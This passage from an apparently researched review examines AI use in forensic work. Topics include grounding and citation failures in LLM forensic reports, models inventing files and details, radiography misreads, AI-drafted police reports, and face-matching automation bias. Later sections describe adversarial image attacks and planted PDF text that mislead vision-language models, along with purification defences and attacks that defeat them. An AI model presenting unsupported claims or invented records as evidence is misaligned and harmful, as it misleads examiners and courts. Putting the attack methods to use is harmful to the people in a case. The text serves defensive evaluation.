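The next step is to check whether the evidence supports each statement. Suppose record 812 shows an outgoing call to the garage at 14:05 UTC, lasting 40 seconds. If the laboratory requires a time zone, the first statement is incomplete without one. If the record showed an incoming call instead, it would contradict that statement. The other two statements are unsupported, because the record doesn't show who was holding the phone or what anyone said. Das and colleagues stress that files, timestamps and identifiers do not by themselves establish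 a user's identity, intent or physical actions.

Some claims fit more than one label, so the researchers ranked the labels. "Contradicted" and "overstated or incomplete" both outrank "supported", which means that a claim that is only partly accurate does not count as supported.

The team then labels every claim a second time, independently. In the study, the two rounds agreed on 494 of the 612 claims. For the other 118, the researchers went back to the evidence and recorded a new decision before seeing the competing labels or the reasons for them. The final file keeps the history of each claim, so others can see how it got its label.

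The three labellers disagreed on 19% of claims, which is a lot when only 171 were found to be flawed. They also co-wrote the paper, and another team might have labelled some claims differently. The large gap between unsupported and contradicted claims would probably remain, but small differences between the models might not.

The method is also slow. At one minute per claim, checking Gemini's 203-claim report once would take nearly three and a half hours. Das and colleagues did not measure the reviewers' time, so the study can't show whether producing a checked draft takes less time than having an examiner write a report from scratch.

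### Why complete recall is not enough

All three models recovered all 27 facts from the public phone. A vendor could truthfully advertise that as a perfect score:

recall = facts recovered / facts that should be there = 27/27 = 100%

But nothing that a model adds to a report can lower its recall. It could include the 27 facts, invent a hundred more and still score 100%. Another measure is needed for what else the report contains:

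grounding = supported claims / all factual claims

On the public phone, the evidence supported 87% of Qwen's claims, 77% of Gemini's and 60% of Llama's, although Llama's report contained every fact that it should have. Recall, the share of expected facts that a report includes, therefore doesn't show which of its claims to believe. It still matters, because a report that leaves out a fact helpful to the defence can do as much harm as one that invents a fact against it.

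Citations should help with that, but their quality varied even more. Of the 189 places that needed a citation, Gemini gave valid ones in 168 and Qwen in 145, while Llama gave no valid citation in 135. Llama had found the right facts, but without valid citations readers can't trace them to the records. The paper doesn't break down how Llama's citations failed, and a consistent formatting mistake would be far less worrying than invented records. Even a valid citation may not support everything a finding claims. Record 812, for example, may be the right record for the phone call but still not be evidence of a sale.

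### Invented files

An invented file is easy to catch if someone tries to open it. In *DFIR-Metric*, Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) asked models to write short programs to search copies of disks for particular text. The models sometimes referred to files, folders, commands or software libraries that did not exist, and the programs crashed. When a written report names a missing file, nothing crashes, and the reader may not check whether the file exists.

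The disk searches were part of a larger test of forensic skill. On 700 exam-style questions, the best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 93%. On about 500 disk searches, no model completed more than five. This gap is a good reason not to judge a forensic tool by its exam results. But the near-zero score is a poor guide to what models can do now, because the tests used models from early 2025, left out the reasoning models of the time, and required an output format so rigid that a correct search could fail over a misplaced comma. Current agents can run a program, read the error message and try again.

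A third part of the test measured whether models hold back when they don't know. It had 150 forensic puzzles, with one point for a correct answer, none for skipping and minus two for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays only when:

p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3

GPT-4.1 answered all 150 puzzles and got 47 right. GPT-4o got 46 right but skipped 18, so it scored higher because each wrong answer lost two points. Wrong answers can do much more harm in a criminal case, and a model that always answers is badly suited to evidence that often contains no answer.

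While testing models for Scout, the triage prototype, Murtuza also found that the smaller ones invented details. Investigators who use Scout establish the findings with ordinary forensic tools, so the model's sentences never become evidence. Murtuza says that someone must also examine the files Scout doesn't flag. Murtuza published no accuracy figures, on the grounds that the models' output varies from run to run.

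### X-rays, wounds and crime scenes

The models in the Android study worked from text. A model can also be wrong about what a photograph or an X-ray shows, and because a reviewer then has no record number to look up, someone qualified has to look at the image.

*Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* (Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with six physicians on 300 X-rays of arm and leg bones. The X-rays all came from medico-legal cases at one Turkish hospital, most often assaults and traffic accidents. Half showed a fracture, which the hospital's specialists and the patients' later treatment had confirmed.

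| Reader | Fractures missed, of 150 | Fractures reported in normal images, of 150 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three forensic physicians | 4 to 35 | 0 to 19 | 82.0 to 98.7% |
| Three emergency physicians | 5 to 21 | 0 to 49 | 79.7 to 98.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 45 | 6 | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 11 | 77.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 133 | 46.3% |

ChatGPT's overall accuracy was within the range of the physicians, though it missed more fractures than any of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a fracture in 133 of 150 normal images, and fewer than half of the fractures it reported were real. For 36% of the normal thigh bones, it also described the type of break or the displacement of the bone, which makes a false report more convincing. In an assault case, a falsely reported fracture could affect the charge and the compensation.

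The physicians' results varied widely. One emergency physician reported fractures in 49 normal images, eight times as many as ChatGPT. The physicians worked without the case file and without knowing where the patient felt pain, so they would probably do better in practice. The team used the consumer versions of the three models with default settings, and all three have since been replaced.

A month later, the team gave the models the same images with the same instructions. It reported that ChatGPT switched between a right and a wrong answer on 12 images, Gemini on 19 and Claude on 32. These counts don't fit the paper's other results. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.8%, or about 16 fewer correct answers out of 300, but the listed changes add up to a net loss of only four. The models clearly changed some answers, and the true number may be higher than the paper lists. If an expert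 relied on one of these models for a report, the same model could give a different answer by the time of the trial. The team did not retest the physicians, who might also have changed their minds on some images.

There is less evidence on photographs of wounds. *From Description to Diagnostics* tested an older model, ChatGPT-4, on gunshot wounds. After several rounds of training, its accuracy was 68% on entrance wounds and 95% on intact skin. The scores for entrance wounds are what one would get by testing only on pictures of entrance wounds, so they don't measure how often the model would mistake an exit wound for an entrance wound. That error could reverse the apparent direction of a shot.

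In *AI as a decision support tool in forensic image analysis*, Farber (2025) had ten retired Israeli police experts rate descriptions of 30 images of whole crime scenes, written by the April 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The models took under two minutes per image, compared with 42 minutes for a person, and averaged 7.4 out of 10 for reliability. Unfounded conclusions made up 24% of their errors, after misidentified objects (32%) and missed critical evidence (30%). These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a description was wrong.

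One expert complained that a model had noted an overturned chair without connecting it to a possible struggle. The complaint is fair if the model is meant to suggest leads, but "there was a struggle" would be an unsupported claim in a report if the chair were the only evidence. If investigators reward a model for making such connections, it needs to keep them separate from its description of the room.

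### Police reports drafted from sound

The best-known AI-drafted reports concern arrests and traffic stops. Draft One, sold by the body-camera maker Axon, writes a first draft of an officer's report. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments that use AI this way.

Draft One drafts police reports from audio. According to Police Magazine, the camera uploads its audio, software transcribes it, and a draft is ready within five minutes of the end of the incident. In an early example from the Associated Press (2024), an Oklahoma City sergeant and his dog searched for suspects for nearly an hour. Writing the report would normally have taken him another 30 to 45 minutes, but the software drafted it from the speech and radio chatter his microphone had picked up.

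The system doesn't receive what the officer saw. If nobody mentions a knife on the table, the transcript won't include it. A deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, quoted in Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department*, said the camera won't know "if they saw something but didn't say it".

Axon's software leaves marked gaps for the officer to fill. A sample in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* has gaps for any checks on a driver's licence and for the reason the officer gave a warning instead of a ticket. Leaving a gap is better than inventing an answer, but the software can do so only where the conversation hints that something is missing, and nothing in the audio would prompt it to leave one for the knife.

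Background sound can also mislead AI tools that draft police reports. In Heber City, Utah, an officer's camera recorded *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the draft stated that the officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), which retells the local television report, calls this the safest kind of error because nobody would approve it. The blog's hypothetical example of a dangerous error is a draft in which a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had reached "toward" it. The argument is sound. Plausible errors rarely make the news, so the known cases are poor evidence of how often drafts are wrong.

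Customers told a trade publication that Draft One performed worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents, loud surroundings and unrelated radio chatter, according to the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group. These include some of the incidents in which an accurate report matters most.

The best evidence for the quality of the drafts comes from Axon, the vendor of Draft One. *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) describes a double-blind comparison in which reports written with Draft One scored significantly better than officers' own on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Police reports are often badly written, so clearer prose is a real benefit. However, none of these five scores measures how accurately a report matches the recording. Axon also found no significant difference in mistakes or omissions between racial groups, but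 that does not show that mistakes were rare.

Claims about time savings are more contested. KQED, a California public broadcaster, reports that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, took eight minutes to write a report with Draft One and 23 without it, a saving of 65%. A Fort Collins sergeant told Police Magazine that the saving was 82%. Police in Campbell, California, estimated that they saved 50 hours in the first month.

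*No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial, found no improvement in writing speed. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Random assignment also deals with a weakness of the Fort Collins comparison, where officers may have used the software for simpler incidents. The trial deserves more weight than police departments' own figures, though it covered only one department and an early version of the product.

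Anchorage police reached a similar conclusion after a three-month test and decided not to keep the software. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that the time officers spent reviewing drafts cut into the time saved by generating them. Differences in review may explain part of the disagreement, because a department can save a lot of time if its officers barely check the drafts. Some of the savings in favourable reports may therefore come from cursory review, though none of these sources measured how carefully officers read the drafts.

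### An expert who could not recall his prompt

In *Matter of Weber*, a case in Saratoga County, New York, nobody could trace an AI-assisted figure back to its source. The case concerned a family trust that had kept a house in the Bahamas until 2022. The beneficiary argued that the trustee, his aunt, should have sold the house years earlier and invested the money. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, calculated what the delay had cost and cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot.

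On the witness stand, Ranson could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, name the sources it had used, or explain how it produced its answers. He insisted that experts in his field generally accepted such tools, but could not name a publication to support this.

As the judge in *Matter of Weber*, Schopf (2024) asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. It answered $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000, all different from Ranson's figure. Agreement to within about 0.3% doesn't show that any of these answers is right. For a given set of assumptions, the calculation has one correct answer, which a spreadsheet would have returned every time.

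Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. Copilot recommended that experts verify them, and he took this as a sign that its developers recognised the need for human supervision. The advice was sensible but weak as evidence, because a model's statements about its own reliability need checking like anything else it writes.

The judge had already rejected Ranson's damages figures for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. They started more than three years too early, left out the $485,000 from the actual sale and were made without the full analysis that Ranson himself called the industry standard. The trustee won, but the judge also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that it should go through a hearing under the Frye standard, the same test that the enhanced video failed in Puloka's case.

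*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises this as an unnecessary special rule for AI. Experts already have a duty to explain their methods, and one who uses a spreadsheet would probably have to hand it over so the other side could check the assumptions. On that view, a reminder to "show their work" would have been enough.

That duty is harder to meet with a chatbot, because the other side can't reproduce the result from the prompt alone. The judge typed the same question three times and got three different answers. An expert would need to save the prompt, the output, the model version and any files given to the model, and then confirm the figure by a reproducible method.

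## What human reviewers catch and miss

Copilot's advice that experts verify its calculations resembles an assurance that defenders of AI in forensic work often offer: a human checks the output.

The value of human review depends on what the reviewer has to check. A reviewer may have to decide whether a face is real, notice that a model's answer doesn't fit a photograph, or compare two faces after a computer has suggested a match. Someone who does well at one of these tasks may do little better than guess at another.

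### Real and synthetic faces

Most people can't tell the best AI-generated faces from real ones. James Dunn of UNSW Sydney, Amy Dawel of the Australian National University and their colleagues showed 125 people 200 faces, half of them AI-generated. The group included 36 super-recognisers, who score exceptionally well on face recognition tests. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the super-recognisers classified 57.3% of the faces correctly. The other participants classified 50.7% correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

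Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Super-recognisers were more likely to be right when they were confident, but the other participants' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. An examiner's certainty that a face is real is therefore poor evidence unless someone has tested that examiner.

According to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), the researchers first screened out pictures with obvious flaws. The remaining synthetic faces tended to be unusually average and symmetrical. Super-recognisers treated this as a sign that a face was synthetic, while other participants tended to assume that older-looking faces were real. Some real people also have very regular faces, so this clue can't establish whether a particular face is synthetic.

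Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers improved their accuracy, but pooling those of ordinary participants didn't. This is expected, because asking more reviewers helps little if each is barely better than chance. If eight people judge independently and a coin toss settles ties, their majority will be right about 66% of the time when each person is right 57.3% of the time, but less than 52% of the time when each is right 50.7% of the time.

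Short training helps some people. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, a team led by Katie Gray spent about five minutes showing participants typical flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and letting them practise with feedback. Separate groups of 61 to 76 people took the test with or without this training. The paper's averages for sensitivity and bias imply the approximate figures in the last column below.

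| Group | Synthetic faces spotted | Real faces wrongly called synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 36% |
| Ordinary participants, untrained | 31% | 46% |
| Ordinary participants, trained | 51% | 51% |

The trained super-recognisers spotted far more synthetic faces without mislabelling more real ones. Training also improved ordinary participants' performance, but only from below chance to chance level. The middle column alone makes their improvement look much larger than it was.

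ANU's article suggests that people can't easily learn to spot AI faces, which seems to conflict with the super-recognisers' gains from training. The results may differ because Gray's team taught people to look for rendering flaws in faces from StyleGAN3, a 2021 generator, while Dunn's team had removed flawed pictures. Such training probably works only while generators keep producing the same flaws.

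Even trained super-recognisers would flag mostly real faces in a photo library where few faces are synthetic. If 100 of 10,000 faces were synthetic, super-recognisers performing at the rates in the table would flag 64 of the synthetic faces and about 3,600 real ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged faces would be synthetic.

People who can detect one generator's images may not be able to detect another's. In Gray's study, untrained ordinary participants judged synthetic faces to be real more often than real ones. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices* reports the opposite result for faces from a diffusion model, with participants judging the real faces to be real more often. Knowing the person may not help either. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people were fooled by pictures of celebrities made with ChatGPT and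 DALL·E.

People also miss most small pixel changes to genuine photographs, as Zhao and colleagues found.

### Checking an answer against the picture

People are much better at checking an answer against a picture, provided they look at the picture. They had little trouble counting a rabbit's four ears when models often reported two, and anyone who opened a photograph of a car park would reject a description of it as a beach.

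Reviewers can't always tell from looking at an image whether the model's answer about it is right. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* points out that users have no signal that the model is responding to a different image from the one they see. If an altered photograph of the moon landing leads a model to call the event fake, the user sees a normal photograph, and nothing visible in it contradicts the model's claim. Similarly, a reviewer who checks a PDF on screen won't see white text planted in it.

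Breitinger and colleagues note that an examiner may see a case only through the model's output, without opening the images. When they tested planted notes, they therefore counted an error as a successful attack unless the model gave a warning specific enough to point the examiner to the error. This standard is sensible, but the team didn't test any examiners, so it rests on an assumption about how they behave.

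Triage makes the problem worse. Suppose a phone holds 10,000 photographs, 50 of which show a particular car. A model flags 40 photographs, 30 of them correctly. A reviewer who opens all 40 will find the ten errors and may conclude that the model is right three times out of four. The other 20 photographs of the car are among the 9,960 that nobody opened. The reviewer would have to open about 1,400 unflagged photographs at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20 it missed.

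### Wrong matches that look right to people

Reviewers can also miss an error even when they have all the evidence, because people make some of the same mistakes as software. Raising the similarity threshold for a match in face recognition software reduces false matches, but those that remain are pairs of strangers who look very much alike.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, measured how well 801 untrained people caught false matches made by four commercial algorithms. Each person judged 12 pairs of high-quality, passport-style photographs without seeing the algorithm's decision. People accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the least strict range tested and 21% in the strictest. They also recognised only 67% of the genuine matches.

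By the paper's own figures, detection fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest setting, so the share of missed errors more than doubled. The paper's discussion instead states that detection fell by more than half.

A stricter threshold is still much safer, even though human review adds less to it. This is no reason for agencies to choose a looser one. Among a million comparisons of different people, a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these error rates would miss about 90 of them. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 produces ten false matches, and reviewers would miss about two.

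Edakoth and colleagues also found that people accepted nearly twice the share of false matches from some algorithms as from others, and they suggest that agencies consider this when buying an algorithm. The advice is reasonable, but each algorithm's result in each range came from only three pairs of faces, so one unusually similar pair could account for much of the difference. The researchers also chose the hardest pairs in each range, which made people seem less accurate. However, the clear photographs made the task easier than comparing faces from security footage.

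Professionals make many errors as well. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes a study in which examiners compared a face with the eight most similar passport photographs from a collection of more than a million and found the right person about 70% of the time. In another study, which used lists of 10 to 100 faces, longer lists led Australian government examiners to make more false identifications and fewer correct ones. In the Michigan case that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, the examiner picked the ninth face on a list of 243.

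By March 2026, face recognition errors had been linked to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail.

### When the computer answers first

Participants in Edakoth and colleagues' study judged the faces without knowing the algorithm's decision. Investigators usually know it, and may also see a candidate's criminal record. Knowing the decision can cause automation bias, and seeing the record can cause contextual bias, in which irrelevant information affects the comparison.

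*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested how similarity scores and personal histories affect face comparisons by 149 untrained people. In each of two tasks, participants compared a photograph of a perpetrator with three candidates, all presumably innocent. Each candidate had a randomly assigned similarity score or piece of personal history. Participants rated how similar each face looked to the perpetrator's, then chose one candidate or none.

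| Information attached at random | Average similarity rating, 1 to 7 | Share of wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |

People saw a face as more similar when it had a higher score (partial eta squared = 0.10, conventionally a medium-sized effect), but they weren't more likely to choose that candidate. They were more likely to choose a candidate with a criminal record, and about half of the wrong identifications were of such a candidate (Cramér's V = 0.38).

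The two tasks don't show that a criminal record is more misleading than a score, because the candidates were White in the task with scores and Black in the task with histories, and most participants were White. Many participants also seem to have read carelessly. Of the 84 who chose a candidate in the second task, 22 chose the man who had been in prison when the crime took place. Stewart and Kukucka argue that inattention probably weakened the effects they measured.

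A plain verdict may influence people more than a score. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment in which a fictitious algorithm labelled 60% of face pairs correctly and 20% wrongly, and left the rest unresolved. Participants followed the labels, including the wrong ones, even when told to ignore them. They relied on the labels more when they had less time, and investigators with a long list of candidates may have very little time.

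*Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024) compared the effects of showing people the software's verdicts and its scores. Only 10% of the face pairs showed different people, and the software was right about every pair. Participants were equally accurate with either kind of help, but those who saw only a verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. No participant got every pair right, so some must have overruled the software when it was correct.

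*Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that face-matching software improved people's accuracy, but people using it still did worse than the software alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often left its errors in place, even on pairs that more than 89% of people would normally judge correctly. This is a serious problem for relying on human review as a safeguard, because a person should have caught those errors.

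Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent bias. In one study described by Stewart and Kukucka, researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint search before giving them to examiners. The examiners more often declared a match with whichever print appeared first, whether or not it was the right one. In another study, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

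### Jurors and fabricated video

Jurors may trust an AI result for the same reasons investigators do. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) quotes Ristovska, who studies video evidence, as saying that people will accept a match from even a poor image "if it is run through AI". This is an expert's opinion rather than a measured effect.

The evidence on fabricated video is better. In one experiment in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a real or fake video and then said whether they thought a woman named Amelia Palmer was guilty. Without a warning, 50 of 60 people who watched the real video thought she was, as did 49 of 56 who watched the fake. A specific warning reduced belief in her guilt among those who watched the fake, but 28 of 50 still thought she was guilty.

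Telling jurors to disregard a fabricated video may therefore not undo its effect, which is a reason for judges to decide on authenticity before jurors see it. But the participants weren't sworn jurors, and they didn't hear opposing lawyers or deliberate together. The result also doesn't show how jurors would respond to an enhanced video, such as the one in Puloka's case, in which the event is real and only some of the detail is false.

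### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Stewart and Kukucka recommend controlling the order in which an examiner receives information. The examiner would first compare the faces without seeing scores or criminal records and write down a decision. The examiner would then see the software's score and could change the decision, but would have to record the change. They acknowledge that this procedure wouldn't necessarily prevent bias, and their experiment didn't test it. But it would at least show a court what the examiner thought before seeing the score.

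The case for hiding criminal records is strong, because they don't help anyone compare two faces and they drew half of the wrong identifications in the experiment. It is weaker for similarity percentages. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) had 180 untrained people search lists of 50 faces in a copy of the Italian police system. Showing the percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy.

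Telling people to ignore the percentages didn't help either. When faces appeared one at a time and the right person was absent, people wrongly chose someone 24% of the time without percentages, 44% with them and 52% when told to ignore them. The differences between conditions fell just short of statistical significance, but each group had only 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. If a laboratory wants examiners to disregard a number, removing it from the screen is safer than telling them to ignore it.

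Naser and colleagues also cast doubt on the popular remedy of showing candidates one at a time, as police often do with eyewitnesses. Stewart and Kukucka suggest this so that people don't simply pick the closest face. In the Italian test, false identifications were lower when people saw many faces together (28%) than when they saw one at a time (40%) or four at a time (41%), but only the difference between many and four was clearly significant. Participants also first had five seconds to memorise the target face, although they could call it up again later. This isn't enough evidence to require either layout, but it shows that advice for eyewitnesses may not suit people comparing photographs.

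A second examiner can catch the first one's errors if neither knows what the other decided. At the strictest setting in Edakoth and colleagues' study, one reviewer accepted 21% of false matches. If two reviewers made independent errors and both had to agree, they would accept about 4% of false matches, but also only 45% of genuine ones, down from 67%. The real reduction in false matches would be smaller, because a close resemblance that fools one person will often fool another. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites evidence that another person's answer can bias people much as a computer's can, so a colleague who merely approves a result they have already seen provides little protection.

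Stewart and Kukucka also propose adding known innocent people to the candidate list. At present, every face on the list is a potential suspect, so a wrong choice can look like a successful search. If the list includes someone who died before the crime, an examiner who chooses that person is clearly wrong. A laboratory could use these errors to estimate how often its examiners guess.

Showing the model's reasoning is a less certain remedy. Mueller's results suggest that a score can reduce overconfidence more than a verdict alone, but a score is much simpler than a written explanation. If a model has misread an altered photograph, its explanation will be based on that misreading, and fluent writing could make the error more convincing. Reasoning is more useful when it identifies something the reviewer can check, such as a mark on a face or the planted note that caused a false label.

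Stewart and Kukucka report that training people to compare faces has had small and inconsistent benefits, and that many users get no training. They cite a 2023 US government report that found only 5% of FBI agents using face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Training may improve accuracy without reducing bias. In the only study they know of that directly compared experienced crime scene investigators with students, misleading information influenced the investigators as much as the students.

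### When people and software work better together

People can use scars, tattoos and other information that face recognition software may ignore. They can also notice absurd errors. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that even very accurate algorithms sometimes match two people of different sexes or races. Software is usually better than people at comparing large numbers of unfamiliar faces in good photographs.

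Combining these strengths can work very well. In 2018, NIST announced that trained face examiners did best when paired with a computer rather than another person. The trade association AFCEA reported on an earlier study in which averaging the scores of all the forensic examiners produced a near-perfect 0.997.

These results seem to contradict Carragher and Hancock, who found that people made the software's results worse. The difference probably comes from how the person and the machine worked together. Edakoth and colleagues distinguish between systems that combine separate judgments by a person and a machine and systems in which a person reviews the machine's decision. When separate judgments are combined, a mistake by one can cancel a mistake by the other, but a person reviewing the machine's decision may copy its mistake or overrule its correct answer.

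Laboratories that want an independent check should therefore record both judgments before either can influence the other. They could also save reviewers' time by sending them only the cases in which the software is uncertain, as *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests. In that study, the algorithm's errors clustered near the threshold for a match. This approach would be riskier for photographs that may be altered, because a model can assign high confidence to a picture it has misread.

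## Limiting what a model reads and what it may do

A reviewer who opens an altered photograph, or a PDF with white text on a white page, sees nothing wrong, so a laboratory needs some protection before the review. It can clean a photograph before the model receives it, choose a model that is harder to fool, restrict the model's tools, and control what the model keeps from one case to the next. Each control protects against some attacks but not others. These controls do little about enhancement that invents detail or reports that contain unsupported claims, because those errors can occur without an attacker.

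### Cleaning the photograph first

Small pixel changes depend on precise colour values, so an obvious defence is to disturb those values. JPEG compression does this with little computation by discarding fine variation that people barely notice. How well it works depends on the attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that compression cut its attack's average success rate across eight models from 43% to about 29%. But Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack succeeded against GPT-5 on 94% of 50 pictures without a defence, and on 90 to 96% after compression. Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack-V2 also remained strong under compression that weakened older attacks.

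Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy infer that their attack doesn't rely only on the fine detail that JPEG compression removes. This fits with other researchers' observation that altered pictures contain faint shapes from the target image. A pale outline of a beach in a picture of a car park can survive compression about as well as the car park itself. Replacing pixels with local averages weakened the attack more than compression did, reducing its success rate on GPT-5 to 56%, but averaging also blurs number plates.

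Diffusion-based purification cleans a picture more thoroughly. Software adds enough random noise to mask the alterations, and a diffusion model then removes the noise. DiffPure, the standard version, cut the average attack success rate in the *Grounding-Driven Attack* tests to 26%, though 54% of the attacks on one open model still worked.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to vision-language models in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*. Their tool, DiffCAP, adds noise in small steps and stops when the picture's embedding barely changes from one step to the next, so each picture gets only as much noise as it seems to need. They compared it with other defences on the open model LLaVA 1.5. In the table, the caption score measures how closely the model's captions match human-written ones, and the text score is the percentage of correct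 answers to questions about words in photographs.

| Defence | Captions, clean | Captions, altered by 4/255 | Text, clean | Text, altered by 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0% |
| Trainable JPEG layer | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| Encoder trained on altered pictures (FARE) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6% | 10.9% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3% | 28.9% |

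Purification almost completely restored the captions. However, on clean pictures, DiffCAP reduced the model's correct answers about text by about a quarter, and DiffPure reduced them by 44%. This is a serious drawback in forensic work, where important photographs often contain number plates, receipts or chat messages.

Purification is also a form of generative enhancement, because the diffusion model replaces what the noise destroyed with plausible detail. Zhao and colleagues note that purification at their strongest setting comes close to regenerating the image. A laboratory that purifies a photograph should therefore treat the result as a derived copy for the model to read, and take any character or facial feature from the original.

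### Attackers who know about the purifier

The attackers in Fu and colleagues' table could inspect the model but didn't know the picture would be purified. The comparison probably favours purification over the other defence, an encoder trained on altered pictures. That encoder is part of the model, so anyone who attacks the model is also attacking the defence.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) gave attackers full knowledge of the purifier. A diffusion model is a neural network too, so an attacker can compute how each colour value affects the purified picture and choose changes that make the purifier produce a wrong result. The researchers also found faults in the software earlier teams had used for this calculation, which had made purification look safer than it was.

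They tested ordinary image classifiers on 256 pictures per collection. On a standard set of small pictures, a classifier behind DiffPure was right about 89% of the time without an attack. With changes of up to 8/255, it classified only 17% of the pictures correctly in all ten purifications. Taking the majority answer raised this to 39%. They then tried smooth changes spread across neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visible difference instead of a perturbation budget. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%, even with majority voting.

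Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against attackers who knew about it, and it held up well. At 8/255, LLaVA's caption score on one collection fell only from 122 to 115. But those attackers approximated the purifier's effect instead of calculating it exactly. In Kassis and colleagues' tests of DiffPure, the majority vote was 72% accurate against an attack that used this kind of approximation, but only 39% accurate against one that used the exact calculation. DiffCAP may be better than DiffPure, but this result doesn't yet establish that.

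*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) proposes a purifier that combines a diffusion model's outputs at several noise levels, and reports that it resists informed attackers better than earlier purifiers. The paper also warns that testing with an attack that skips part of the purifier's calculation can severely overstate the purifier's protection. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published attack designed to break CoDefend, a purifier for multimodal models, so CoDefend's strength against such an attack is untested.

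Most suspects have less access than the attackers in *DiffBreak*, who could inspect both the purifier and the classifier. A suspect who alters photographs without knowing about the purifier is more like the attacker in the *Grounding-Driven Attack* tests, where purification stopped some attacks but not most. But if a forensic product combined a public purifier with an open model, a suspect could study the same combination offline.

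### A sturdier encoder, or more questions

Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they train the encoder on altered pictures so that it learns to give them the same embeddings as the originals. A laboratory that uses a commercial model can't do this and depends on the vendor to do it.

The protection fades quickly as the changes grow. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) tested three encoders of this kind on 12 collections of pictures. With changes of up to 1/255, the encoders classified 23 to 31% of pictures correctly. At 8/255, all three scored below 0.5%. On unaltered pictures they scored 43 to 54%, compared with 67% for the ordinary encoder, so a laboratory that used them would make more errors on unaltered photographs.

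*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) changes the question and leaves the picture and the model unmodified. Another language model rewrites the question in five ways and splits each version into three simple questions about the picture. The vision-language model answers all 15, and the software combines the answers by vote. In one example, an altered picture made a model choose "jeans" over "T-shirt", but asking which garment was most prominent, and where, restored the answer "T-shirt".

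The rewording raised LLaVA's accuracy on general questions from 45% to 75% when pictures were altered by up to 2/255. JPEG compression alone raised it to 68%, and the two together raised it to 77%. When the attackers took the rewording into account, accuracy was still 70 to 74%.

Those results are probably weaker than they look. On the same model and collection of questions, with the same budget, Fu and colleagues' attack cut the undefended model's accuracy to 3%, compared with 45% in Xu and colleagues' test. Xu and colleagues may therefore have tested their defence against a weak attack, though the two teams may also have selected and scored questions differently. Xu and colleagues' method also raised accuracy on one set of clean pictures from 63% to 76%, so part of the gain comes from better questioning rather than resistance to attacks. The same doubt applies to the commercial models.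 GPT-5's accuracy on altered pictures rose from 81% to 90%, but Xu and colleagues don't report how much the method helps it with clean ones.

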